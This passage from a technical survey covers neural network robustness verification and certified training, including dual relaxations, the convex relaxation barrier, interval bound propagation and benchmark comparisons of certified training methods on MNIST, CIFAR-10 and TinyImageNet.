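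The activation relaxation took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, or about 17 days for 1,000 images, compared with 5 minutes per image for the linear program. The matrix $P$ has a row and a column for every input and every hidden unit, so its number of entries grows with the square of the number of units. The program was too slow to run at every training step, and Raghunathan and colleagues used it only to certify finished networks. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) later made memory use grow only linearly with the number of units by working on the dual. For Euclidean balls, *SDP-CROWN* (2025) achieved some of the relaxation's tightness with backward passes, which need much less computation.

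## 2018 to 2020: one dual framework and its shared limit

Semidefinite bounds took minutes per image, so most verifiers continued to bound each hidden unit separately with linear inequalities. Several research groups published such methods in 2018 and 2019, some deriving them from duality and others propagating linear inequalities through the network layer by layer. All these methods turned out to approximate the same dual problem, whose optimum limits how tight their bounds can be.

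### A multiplier for every equation

Dvijotham and colleagues apply duality to the exact network equations, without first relaxing the ReLUs. Keep the symbols of Wong and Kolter's backward pass, including its starting vector $\nu_k$, here also called $c$, for which the margin is $c^\top \hat z_k$. Put multipliers $\nu_{i+1}$ on the linear equations and $\hat\nu_i$ on the ReLU equations:

$$D(\nu,\hat\nu) = \max \Big[ c^\top\hat z_k + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\nu_{i+1}^\top\big(W_iz_i + b_i - \hat z_{i+1}\big) + \sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\hat\nu_i^\top\big(\max\{\hat z_i,0\} - z_i\big) \Big] .$$

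The maximum is over all inputs $z_1$ in the ball, all $\hat z_i$ between known limits $\ell_i$ and $u_i$, and all $z_i$ between $\max\{\ell_i,0\}$ and $\max\{u_i,0\}$. These values need not satisfy the network's equations. When they do, as with the values the network computes, every multiplier is multiplied by zero and the bracket equals the true margin. Hence $D$ is at least the worst margin for any choice of multipliers, positive or negative.

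Each variable now appears in a term of its own, and the maximum splits into small problems:

| Variable | Contribution to $D$ |
|---|---|
| Input | $(W_1^\top\nu_2)^\top x + \varepsilon\lVert W_1^\top\nu_2\rVert_1$ |
| Output $z$ of a hidden unit | the larger value of $(W_i^\top\nu_{i+1} - \hat\nu_i)_s\, z$ at the two ends of its interval |
| Input $\hat z$ of an unstable unit | $\max\{-\nu\ell,\; 0,\; (\hat\nu-\nu)u\}$ |
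| Biases | $\sum_i \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i$ |

The third row is the maximum of $\hat\nu\max(\hat z,0) - \nu\hat z$. This function is piecewise linear with a single kink at $0$, so it reaches its maximum at $\hat z = \ell$, $0$ or $u$. For a stable unit, it reaches its maximum at $\ell$ or $u$.

In the two-neuron example of the earlier sections, the quantity to bound is $z_1 + z_2$, whose true maximum is 2, and both hidden inputs range from $-2$ to 2. Set $\hat\nu = 1$ for both units, which matches the output weights, and give both the same $\nu = t$ between 0 and 1. The bound is

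$$2t + 2\max\{2t,\; 2-2t\} .$$

At $t = 0$ the bound is 4, the same as interval arithmetic gives. It falls to 3.4 at $t = 0.3$ and to 3 at $t = 0.5$, then rises again.

$D$ is a maximum of functions that are linear in the multipliers, so it is convex, and a subgradient method can minimize it. Each step changes the multiplier of each equation according to how far the maximizing values violate that equation. A user can stop at any step with a valid bound. If the example's margin were $z_1 + z_2 - 3.5$, the value $t = 0.3$ would already certify the input. Salman and colleagues point out that a solver for the primal relaxation gives no such guarantee if stopped early.

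*Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) explains that the limits $\ell$ and $u$ tighten the dual without changing the true maximum. Without them, the best bound in the example would be infinite. Dvijotham and colleagues also contrast their dual with Wong and Kolter's, whose backward pass computes most multipliers from later ones and so makes the bound a nonconvex function of the slopes that remain free.

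### What the dual computes for a nonconvex network

Dvijotham and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the dual is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's linear program, although their derivation does not use the triangle relaxation. For fixed multipliers, each unit's problem maximizes a linear function over the points $(\hat z, \max\{\hat z,0\})$ of the ReLU's graph. Replacing each graph with its convex hull, the triangle, does not change these maxima or $D$, so by linear programming duality the smallest $D$ equals the optimum of Ehlers's program.

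At the best multipliers in the example, each unit's term equals 1 at both $\hat z = -2$ and $\hat z = 2$. The linear program's solution gives each unit the input 1 and the output 1.5, the average of the graph points $(-2,0)$ and $(2,2)$ with weights $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$. No input makes the network produce this average. Searching longer for multipliers therefore cannot close the gap between 2 and 3.

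The dual is more useful for other activation functions, since it only requires solving a one-dimensional problem for each unit. It also allows any input set over which linear functions are easy to maximize, such as images with at most a given number of changed pixels. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore ran their comparison on networks with sigmoid and tanh units, allowing 300 seconds for each image and target class. For perturbations of up to 2 of the 255 pixel levels, the certified error nearly matched the error under attack. The gradient relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues gave a nontrivial bound only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units. In another test, Dvijotham and colleagues bounded how often a classifier of GitHub repositories could switch its prediction over time if an attacker changed each feature by up to 3%.

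Two cases have stronger guarantees, both for a single hidden layer with a smooth activation function and a Euclidean ball. If $\varepsilon$ is below a threshold that depends on the weights, repeatedly moving to the point on the ball's boundary in the direction of the current gradient converges to the true worst input. For larger $\varepsilon$, one can replace the margin with its second-order approximation and maximize that exactly with a semidefinite program, because the ball is a single quadratic constraint. The error is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^3$. Neither result covers ReLUs, whose derivative jumps at zero.

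### Fast verifiers as choices of multipliers

Many verifiers do not search for multipliers at all. They bound each ReLU by one line from above and one from below, and substitute these bounds layer by layer until the output has linear bounds in terms of the input. Salman and colleagues show that this procedure and the backward pass compute the same thing. Choosing the lines amounts to choosing feasible multipliers with $\hat\nu_i = W_i^\top\nu_{i+1}$:

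| Verifier | $\nu$ for an unstable unit with $\hat\nu \ge 0$ | $\nu$ for an unstable unit with $\hat\nu < 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | $0$ | $0$ |
| Wong and Kolter, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify | $\frac{u}{u-\ell}\hat\nu$ | $\frac{u}{u-\ell}\hat\nu$ |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | $\frac{u}{u-\ell}\hat\nu$ | $\hat\nu$ if $u > \lvert\ell\rvert$, otherwise $0$ |

Verifiers in the same row can differ in other ways. For example, DeepZ and DeepPoly account for floating-point rounding errors, and Neurify adds a search for actual counterexamples.

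CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope $\alpha$ of the lower line separately for each unit to keep the relaxed region small. The area between the line $\alpha\hat z$ and the ReLU is $\tfrac12\alpha\ell^2 + \tfrac12(1-\alpha)u^2$, which is smallest at $\alpha = 1$ if $u > |\ell|$ and at $\alpha = 0$ if $u < |\ell|$. According to Salman and colleagues, choosing slopes this way gives better verification results than a single shared slope. But a smaller area does not guarantee a tighter bound. For the earlier margin $-\max(\tilde x,0) - 0.5$ with $\tilde x$ between $-1$ and 3, the rule sets $\alpha = 1$ and gives an upper bound of $+0.5$, which is worse than the $+0.25$ from Wong and Kolter's slope.

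### Why they share a limit

Salman and colleagues place all these methods in one family of relaxations. Each activation function $\sigma$ lies between a convex function $\underline\sigma$ and a concave function $\overline\sigma$ on its interval, and the relaxation replaces $z = \sigma(\hat z)$ by

$$\underline\sigma(\hat z) \le z \le \overline\sigma(\hat z) .$$

The tightest choice of the two functions describes the convex hull of the activation's graph. For a ReLU this is the triangle.

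Their first theorem states that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value if $\underline\sigma$ and $\overline\sigma$ have bounded slopes. For ReLU networks, the relaxation is a linear program, so this already follows from linear programming duality. For curved activation functions, the usual argument relies on Slater's condition, which can fail. If a unit has zero weights, a bias of $-1$ and the limits $-1$ and 1, its input can only be $-1$. The upper and lower functions meet there, so no point satisfies both inequalities strictly. The proof instead shows that small violations of the constraints change the optimal value at most in proportion to their size.

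The second theorem extends the result of Dvijotham and colleagues to other activation functions, including sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over windows that do not overlap. The dual of the original nonconvex problem has the same optimum as the dual of the tightest relaxation in the family. For fixed limits $\ell$ and $u$, this gives

$$\text{margin under attack} \;\le\; \text{worst margin} \;\le\; \text{optimum of the tightest relaxation} \;=\; \min_{\nu,\hat\nu} D \;\le\; D \text{ at any chosen multipliers} .$$

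A faster algorithm or a better choice of lines can reduce only the last gap. Salman and colleagues call the remaining limit the convex relaxation barrier.

### Twenty-two years of computing

Salman and colleagues measured how far the barrier is from the true worst case in practice, which the theorems do not establish. They solved the triangle program exactly. Working layer by layer, they solved two linear programs for every hidden unit, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit, and then one for each wrong class. The experiments involved about 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

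The table shows the share of MNIST test images on which each method found an error or could not rule one out. All networks have two hidden layers of 100 units, except one with a single hidden layer of 500. The exact solver is Tjeng and Tedrake's mixed-integer method, limited to an hour per problem. Its two figures are the proven lower and upper bounds on the robust error. The last column gives the share of the gap between the PGD figure and Wong and Kolter's bound that the exact linear program closed.

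| Training | $\varepsilon$ | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact solver | Optimal linear program | Wong and Kolter's bound | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% | 35% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% | 18% |
| ordinary | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% | 3% |
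| PGD | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% | 36% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 1.62% | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% | 36% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% | 18% |
| PGD, one layer of 500 | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% | 13% |
| on the dual bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% | 22% |
| on the dual bound | 0.2 | 15.72% | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% | 53% |
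| on the dual bound | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% | 70% |
| on the dual bound | 0.4 | 67.97% | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% | 71% |

For the networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the exact program closed between 3% and 36% of the gap. Weak attacks cannot explain most of the remaining gap. For the network with one hidden layer, the exact solver proved that the robust error is at most 30.81%, but the best linear program could not bring its bound below 60.14%. The relaxation therefore accounts for at least 29 percentage points. The limits on that network's hidden units are also exact, so all of this looseness comes from bounding the units separately.

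The barrier is much lower for networks trained on the dual bound. The exact solver finished on these networks, and the linear program overstated the true error by 2.8 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and by less than half a point at 0.3 and 0.4. But the last two networks are of little use because they misclassify 39% and 68% of unperturbed images.

A second experiment searched for the largest $\varepsilon$ each method could certify, on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. It included convolutional networks and networks with nine hidden layers. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest successful perturbation that PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified size. The ratio was below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained on the dual bound, and between 1.5 and 2 for all the CIFAR-10 networks. Solving the linear programs exactly improved the certified sizes only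 slightly. This evidence is weaker than the MNIST error rates because it covers only ten images per dataset and PGD may miss smaller successful perturbations.

### What the barrier does not cover

The barrier arises because the triangle relaxation takes the convex hull of each activation separately, not from convexity alone. In the two-neuron example, the relaxation allows the output pair $(1.5,1.5)$, which the convex hull of everything the whole network can compute excludes. Maximizing the margin over this full hull would give the exact answer, because the margin is linear in the network's last-layer variables. However, the full hull is hard to describe in general, because verification is NP-hard.

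Salman and colleagues state that their result does not cover semidefinite relaxations like those in the previous section, relaxations of a ReLU together with the linear layer before it, or methods that split unstable neurons into cases. Even a relaxation of one neuron at a time can pass the barrier. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) uses one that takes account of the neuron's individual inputs rather than only their weighted sum.

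Networks can be trained to have good certificates despite the barrier. Salman and colleagues note that training on interval bounds, which are often even looser, had produced some of the best certified accuracies of the time.

### Reaching the same optimum faster

Twenty-two CPU-years is too much for a verifier in regular use. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, approach the same optimum with fewer multipliers. They start from the triangle program and cut the network into blocks, each made of one layer of ReLUs and the linear layer after it. The first block contains only the input set and the first linear layer. Each vector $\hat z_i$ between two blocks gets two copies, $\hat z_{A,i}$ as the output of one block and $\hat z_{B,i}$ as the input of the next. Multipliers $\rho_i$ penalize disagreement between the copies:

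$$q(\rho) = \max \Big[ c^\top \hat z_{A,k} + \sum_{i=2}^{k-1} \rho_i^\top\big(\hat z_{A,i} - \hat z_{B,i}\big) \Big] .$$

The blocks no longer share variables, so a computer can solve them separately. For each unstable unit, it only compares the three corners of the triangle. The matrix operations are the same as in ordinary forward and backward passes, which run well on a GPU.

For the same $\nu$, this dual is never looser than the one of Dvijotham and colleagues. Their dual allows a unit's output $z$ to differ from the ReLU value $\max\{\hat z,0\}$ and weights the difference by $\hat\nu$ in the objective. Requiring the two to be equal restricts the maximization, so $q(\nu) \le D(\nu,\hat\nu)$ for every $\hat\nu$. In the two-neuron example with $\nu = 0.5$, setting $\hat\nu = 0.6$ gives $D = 4.6$, while $q = 3$. The two duals have the same optimal value. The search can also start from Wong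 and Kolter's multipliers, so that the first bound matches theirs.

Bunel and colleagues offer two solvers, one that follows subgradients and one that adds a quadratic penalty on the disagreement between copies. With the penalty, each step takes more computation, but the best step size can be calculated. They tested both solvers on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, adversarially trained at $8/255$ and checked at $12/255$. Given equal time, both usually found tighter bounds than a subgradient search on the older dual. De Palma and colleagues report that the older dual and the decomposition both come very close to the linear program's optimum in a fraction of a standard solver's time.

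The largest time savings came in exact verification, where a search that splits unstable neurons into cases computes thousands of bounds. The table gives average times on three CIFAR-10 networks and, in brackets, the share of problems unsolved after an hour.

| Method for the bounds | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, a commercial solver | 1,589 s (10.6%) | 2,912 s (50.7%) | 3,007 s (54.0%) |
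| Dual of Dvijotham and colleagues | 427 s (6.5%) | 1,049 s (20.0%) | 509 s (9.6%) |
| Decomposition, subgradients | 377 s (5.8%) | 920 s (18.0%) | 390 s (7.2%) |
| Decomposition, quadratic penalty | 369 s (5.8%) | 891 s (18.0%) | 385 s (6.8%) |

Hardware accounts for part of the dual methods' advantage over Gurobi. Gurobi ran on one processor core and solved the cases one after another, while the dual methods ran on a GPU and handled 200 to 300 cases at a time. Comparing the dual methods with each other is fairer, and the decomposition with a quadratic penalty reduced running time by 14% to 24% in that comparison.

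## 2018 to 2026: training with loose and with tight bounds

When a planner replaces a safe approximation of a robust constraint with a tighter one, every plan that was feasible under the old approximation remains feasible. The optimal cost therefore cannot rise, and because the problem is convex, a solver finds the optimum.

Only part of this argument carries over to networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the highest certified accuracy that any weights can reach is at least as high with the tighter one. This is because, at the best weights for the looser relaxation, the tighter one certifies all the same images and perhaps more. But training minimizes a nonconvex function by gradient descent, which may not find the best weights, and the choice of bound affects which weights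 it finds. In practice, the loosest bound in common use has often produced the networks with the highest certified accuracy.

### Interval bound propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks on interval arithmetic alone. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives each value in the network an interval with centre $\mu$ and radius $r$. At the input, $\mu = x$ and every radius is $\varepsilon$. A linear layer changes them to

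$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r ,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU acts on the two ends of the interval, $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$, and the results give the next centre and radius. The table follows the two-neuron example of the earlier sections, with $m = z_1 + z_2 - 2.7$ and $\varepsilon = 1$.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
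| Each input | 0 | 1 | $[-1, 1]$ |
| Input of each hidden unit | 0 | 2 | $[-2, 2]$ |
| Output of each hidden unit | 1 | 1 | $[0, 2]$ |
| Margin | −0.7 | 2 | $[-2.7, 1.3]$ |

The upper bound on the margin is $+1.3$, compared with $+0.3$ from the linear dual and a true maximum of $-0.7$.

Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be quite weak for general networks, but they show that training can adapt a network until the bound is tight. If training sets both weights on $\tilde x_2$ to zero in the example, both hidden units compute $\max(\tilde x_1, 0)$. The true maximum of $z_1 + z_2$ is still 2, but the interval bound falls from 4 to 2. However, the network can no longer use $\tilde x_2$.

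Training on the full interval bound from the start is unstable. As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe, Gowal and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$ gradually over hundreds of passes through the data and minimized

$$\kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{IBP}} ,$$

with $\kappa$ falling from 1 to 0. The second term uses the same theorem as Wong and Kolter's training loss, with interval bounds on the margins in place of dual ones.

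CROWN-IBP (2020) combines the two kinds of bound. It computes the limits of the hidden units by interval arithmetic and then bounds the margin with a single backward pass of CROWN. This makes the computation grow linearly with the depth of the network instead of quadratically, according to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024). In the original method, a weight $\beta$ shifts the loss from the CROWN-IBP bound to the pure interval bound as training proceeds. On the two-neuron example, CROWN-IBP gives the linear bound of $+0.3$, because interval arithmetic is exact for the first layer.

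### Tighter bounds, worse networks

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same networks with five different bounds. They measured each bound's tightness on one ordinarily trained MNIST network by plotting the share of images certified as a function of $\varepsilon$ and computing the area under the curve. The last three columns give certified accuracy after training, at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST and $8/255$ for CIFAR-10.

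| Bound used in training | Tightness | Continuous in the weights | Sensitivity | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 74.0% | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 57.0% | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to IBP | 2.15 | no | high | 70.5% | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's linear dual | 3.00 | yes | high | 64.2% | 69.8% | 22.8% |
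| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 57.3% | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP beat the linear dual in every test, including by 17 percentage points on the convolutional MNIST network. CROWN-IBP was the only bound that beat IBP in any test, by 0.7 percentage points on one Fashion-MNIST network.

The comparison with hBox shows most clearly that the problem lies in the optimization. hBox uses intervals only for unstable units and keeps the exact linear relations elsewhere, so it is strictly tighter than IBP. The fully connected network trained with IBP would therefore have certified accuracy of at least 74.0% under hBox, but gradient descent on the hBox bound reached only 57.0%.

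Interval training has the same advantage on larger networks at large perturbations. At $8/255$ on CIFAR-10, the residual network that Wong and colleagues trained on the linear dual in 2018 had a certified accuracy of 21.8% and a clean accuracy of 28.7%. Kaulen and colleagues list 35.3% and 48.5% for interval training as tuned by *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods. At $2/255$ the advantage in certified accuracy is much smaller, with 56.0% for interval training and 53.9% for the residual network, and the residual network had slightly higher clean accuracy. Networks, training schedules and verifiers all changed between these results, so the differences do not measure the effect of the bound alone.

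### Jumps and curvature

Jovanović and colleagues propose an explanation based on how each bound changes with the weights. In a small example adapted from theirs, the margin is $-\max(\tilde x + w, 0) - 1$, with $x = 0$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a single trainable parameter $w$ between $-1$ and 1. The true worst margin is $-1$ for every such $w$, and IBP computes it exactly.

CROWN uses a lower line of slope 0 when $w \le 0$ and slope 1 when $w > 0$. Its bound is $-1$ for $w \le 0$ and $-w$ for $w > 0$, so it jumps from $-1$ to 0 as $w$ increases past zero. The gradient is zero to the left of the jump, so it does not indicate that the jump is there. In one experiment, gradient descent on the CROWN bound crossed such a jump and ended at a worse value than it reached with IBP, even though better values existed under CROWN.

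Wong and Kolter's slope changes continuously with the weights, and so does their bound. In the example it is

$$\frac{1 - w^2}{2} - 1 ,$$

which rises to $-0.5$ at $w = 0$ and falls to $-1$ at both ends. Gradient descent therefore pushes $w$ away from zero, although the true worst margin is the same everywhere in this range.

This curvature builds up with depth. If the first-layer weights move a distance $\delta$ in a fixed direction, the linear dual becomes a ratio of polynomials in $\delta$. Jovanović and colleagues call the highest possible degree the sensitivity of the bound. For two hidden layers of 100 units, their formula gives a degree of up to 60,000 for both the linear dual and CROWN. The interval bound is piecewise linear, so its degree is 1. The figure of 60,000 is an upper limit and does not account for the size of the coefficients, so a real loss may be much smoother.

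They also tested the effect of jumps separately from tightness by loosening IBP on purpose. One version widened the interval before every ReLU by a constant amount. Other versions were always tighter, widening it by at most that amount, but the amount jumped as the weights changed. In one setting, certified accuracy on MNIST was 73.4% with constant widening, 78.3% with few jumps and 24.9% with many. The extra tightness thus helped when jumps were rare, but frequent jumps outweighed its benefit.

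Repairing the tighter bounds directly was less successful, and none of the modified bounds tested produced better networks than IBP. For example, fixing the slope of CROWN's lower line at 1 removes the jump caused by switching between slopes, but it creates a new one where a unit becomes always inactive.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local minima cause the problem, removing them should let tighter bounds train better networks. Balauca and colleagues tested this by averaging the loss over random changes to the weights:

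$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta + \sigma\xi)\big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal N(0, I) .$$

They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable under mild conditions, and that its local minima are less sharp. On a small convolutional network, $\sigma = 10^{-6}$ left an unwanted local minimum in place, $5\cdot10^{-5}$ removed it, and $5\cdot10^{-4}$ flattened almost the whole loss.

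The average has no closed form, so two methods, PGPE and RGS, estimate it by sampling. PGPE uses only values of the loss, while RGS uses gradients and is up to 40 times faster. The table shows certified accuracy with and without smoothing. DeepPoly is mathematically the same bound as CROWN.

| Bound | Tightness | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.55 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
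| CROWN-IBP | 1.68 | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 2.93 | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With either smoothing method, certified accuracy increases with tightness. This strongly supports the optimization explanation, because the bounds stay the same and only how the loss is minimized changes. In practice, though, the best smoothed result is only 0.65 percentage points above ordinary IBP, and smoothing makes IBP itself worse. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that the leading methods still rely on IBP, combined with attacks.

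### Mixing attacks with intervals

Pure interval training lowers clean accuracy because it penalizes weights for looseness in the bound as well as for real weaknesses. Mixed losses reduce the penalty for looseness by using a value between the interval bound on the loss and the loss under attack.

SABR (2023) applies IBP to a small box around an input that an attack has found. In the two-neuron example, suppose the attack finds $(1,0)$ and the box has radius 0.1. The box must stay inside the original ball, so its centre is $(0.9, 0)$. Both hidden inputs then lie in $[0.7, 1.1]$, and the margin is at most $2.2 - 2.7 = -0.5$, close to the true maximum of $-0.7$. But this value bounds the margin only within the small box. If the attack had stopped at $(0,0)$, SABR would have computed $-2.3$, well below the true maximum.

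MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}} .$$

CC-IBP averages the margins before applying the loss. In the example with two classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, the attack loss is 0.40 and the interval loss is 1.54, and MTL-IBP averages these to get 0.97. CC-IBP averages the margins $-0.7$ and $1.3$ to get $0.3$, which gives a loss of 0.85. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) calls a loss expressive if it moves continuously and monotonically from the attack loss to the interval loss as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. TAPS instead splits the network, using IBP for the first part and an attack for the second. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's smaller box.

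Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. De Palma's CC-DIST trains the new network to match the teacher's features, the values just before the last linear layer, using both attacked inputs and interval bounds. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT trains the new network so that its class probabilities on an attacked image match the teacher's on the clean image, and adds an ordinary IBP loss. The IBP loss needs only a small weight, $\alpha$. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues varied $\alpha$ between 0.0005 and 0.05. As they lowered it, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

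A low mixed loss does not prove that an image is robust, so these methods depend on a verifier after training. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, Kaulen and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 51.35% with an incomplete verifier and 63.24% with one that also splits unstable neurons into cases. At $8/255$, the figures are 34.64% and 35.44%.

### Results under equal conditions

Hyperparameters, the settings that a user chooses before training, strongly affect all these methods. *CTBENCH* retrained them with systematic tuning and found that almost all did better than their original papers reported. It also found that the advantage of recent methods shrank considerably once the older ones were tuned as carefully.

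Kaulen and colleagues object that reporting a single result per method hides the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. They ran an automated search of 300 trials for each combination of method and benchmark, always with the same seven-layer convolutional network, to find the settings at which neither accuracy could improve without lowering the other. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The rows marked "retuned" come from this search. Kaulen and colleagues list two settings for each case, and these rows show the one with the higher certified accuracy. The other rows come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

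| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
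| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

At $8/255$, the best certified accuracy in the table is only half a percentage point above that of retuned IBP, a method from 2018. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant, because results vary by about that much between random seeds. They conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. SortNet, a different type of network whose design limits how fast the scores can change with the input, reaches 40.39% at this radius but does much worse than the leading methods on the other two benchmarks.

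Methods have improved at the smaller radii, where SABR and MTL-IBP are far ahead of IBP in both clean and certified accuracy. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy at $2/255$, but its lead over CC-DIST is again only about half a point, and CC-DIST has higher clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy for AD-CERT, but retuned MTL-IBP beats it by 2.5 points. Nobody has yet tuned the two teacher-based methods with the same search.

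Many of these figures are also somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed common practice in the field and tuned the settings on the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search at $2/255$ with separate images for tuning, every method's trade-off became worse.

Certified networks still give up much clean accuracy. AD-CERT's teacher for $8/255$ classifies 73.55% of clean images correctly, 20 points more than the certified network. Under a strong attack, the teacher's accuracy is only about 5 points higher, at 41.99% compared with 36.69%. But the verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

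### The dual in training and in verification

The leading training methods are no longer based on Wong and Kolter's loss. De Palma calls IBP the most successful source of bounds for training, while modern verifiers combine tighter relaxations with a search over cases. *SDP-CROWN* lists Wong and Kolter's method among the linear bounds that now dominate verification.

CROWN-IBP still uses a linear dual bound in training. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues, it did best on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ when the linear bound kept a substantial weight $\beta$ until the end of training. Its certified accuracy in that setting was 5 points higher than IBP's. At $8/255$, it needed a final $\beta$ close to zero.

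## 2019 to 2026: multipliers for joint constraints and for case splits

Verifiers certify interval-trained networks with much tighter bounds than those used in training. They overcome the convex relaxation barrier by adding inequalities that the triangle relaxation lacks, and by splitting unstable neurons into cases. Both steps add constraints to the linear program, and each new constraint adds a multiplier to the dual. So a verifier can still bound the margin with backward passes, and it can stop at any time with a valid bound.

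### One neuron and all its inputs

The triangle relaxation relates a unit's output $z$ to a single number, the weighted sum $\hat z$ of its inputs. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relate the output to the separate inputs instead. Suppose a unit computes $z = \max(w^\top x + b, 0)$, where each input $x_i$ lies between $L_i$ and $U_i$ and every weight is positive. (A negative weight swaps the roles of $L_i$ and $U_i$.) Let $\ell(I)$ be the value of $w^\top x + b$ when the inputs in the set $I$ are at their lower limits and all others are at their upper limits. If $\ell(I) \ge 0$, but moving one more input $h$ to its lower limit makes the value negative, then

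$$z \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} w_i(x_i - L_i) + \frac{\ell(I)}{U_h - L_h}(x_h - L_h) .$$

The right-hand side is linear and $z$ is convex in $x$, so it is enough to check the corners of the box. The right-hand side is never negative, so the inequality holds at corners where $z = 0$. At a corner with $x_h = U_h$, the right-hand side equals the value of $w^\top x + b$ after raising every input outside $I$ to its upper limit, so it is at least $w^\top x + b$. At a corner with $x_h = L_h$, raising every input outside $I$ except $h$ to its upper limit gives the right-hand side plus $\ell(I \cup \{h\})$. Since $\ell(I \cup \{h\})$ is negative, the right-hand side is larger than $w^\top x + b$.

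Together with $z \ge 0$, $z \ge w^\top x + b$ and the limits on $x$, these inequalities describe the convex hull of the unit's graph over the whole box. In the two-neuron example of the earlier sections they are

$$z_1 \le \tilde x_1 + 1, \quad z_1 \le \tilde x_2 + 1, \qquad z_2 \le \tilde x_1 + 1, \quad z_2 \le 1 - \tilde x_2 .$$

The average of the two inequalities for $z_1$ is the upper edge of its triangle, so each pair of inequalities is tighter than the triangle. Adding $z_1 \le \tilde x_2 + 1$ and $z_2 \le 1 - \tilde x_2$ gives $z_1 + z_2 \le 2$, which is the true maximum, whereas the triangles allowed 3.

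A unit with $d$ nonzero weights can have up to $\lceil d/2\rceil\binom{d}{\lceil d/2\rceil}$ such inequalities, which is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten and about $5 \cdot 10^{30}$ for a hundred. But a solver needs only those that its current solution violates, and it can find the most violated one quickly. It sorts the inputs by the fraction of the way each has moved from $L_i$ to $U_i$, smallest first, and adds them to $I$ in that order as long as $\ell(I)$ stays nonnegative. The first input that would make $\ell(I)$ negative becomes $h$. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a linear-time version that avoids sorting.

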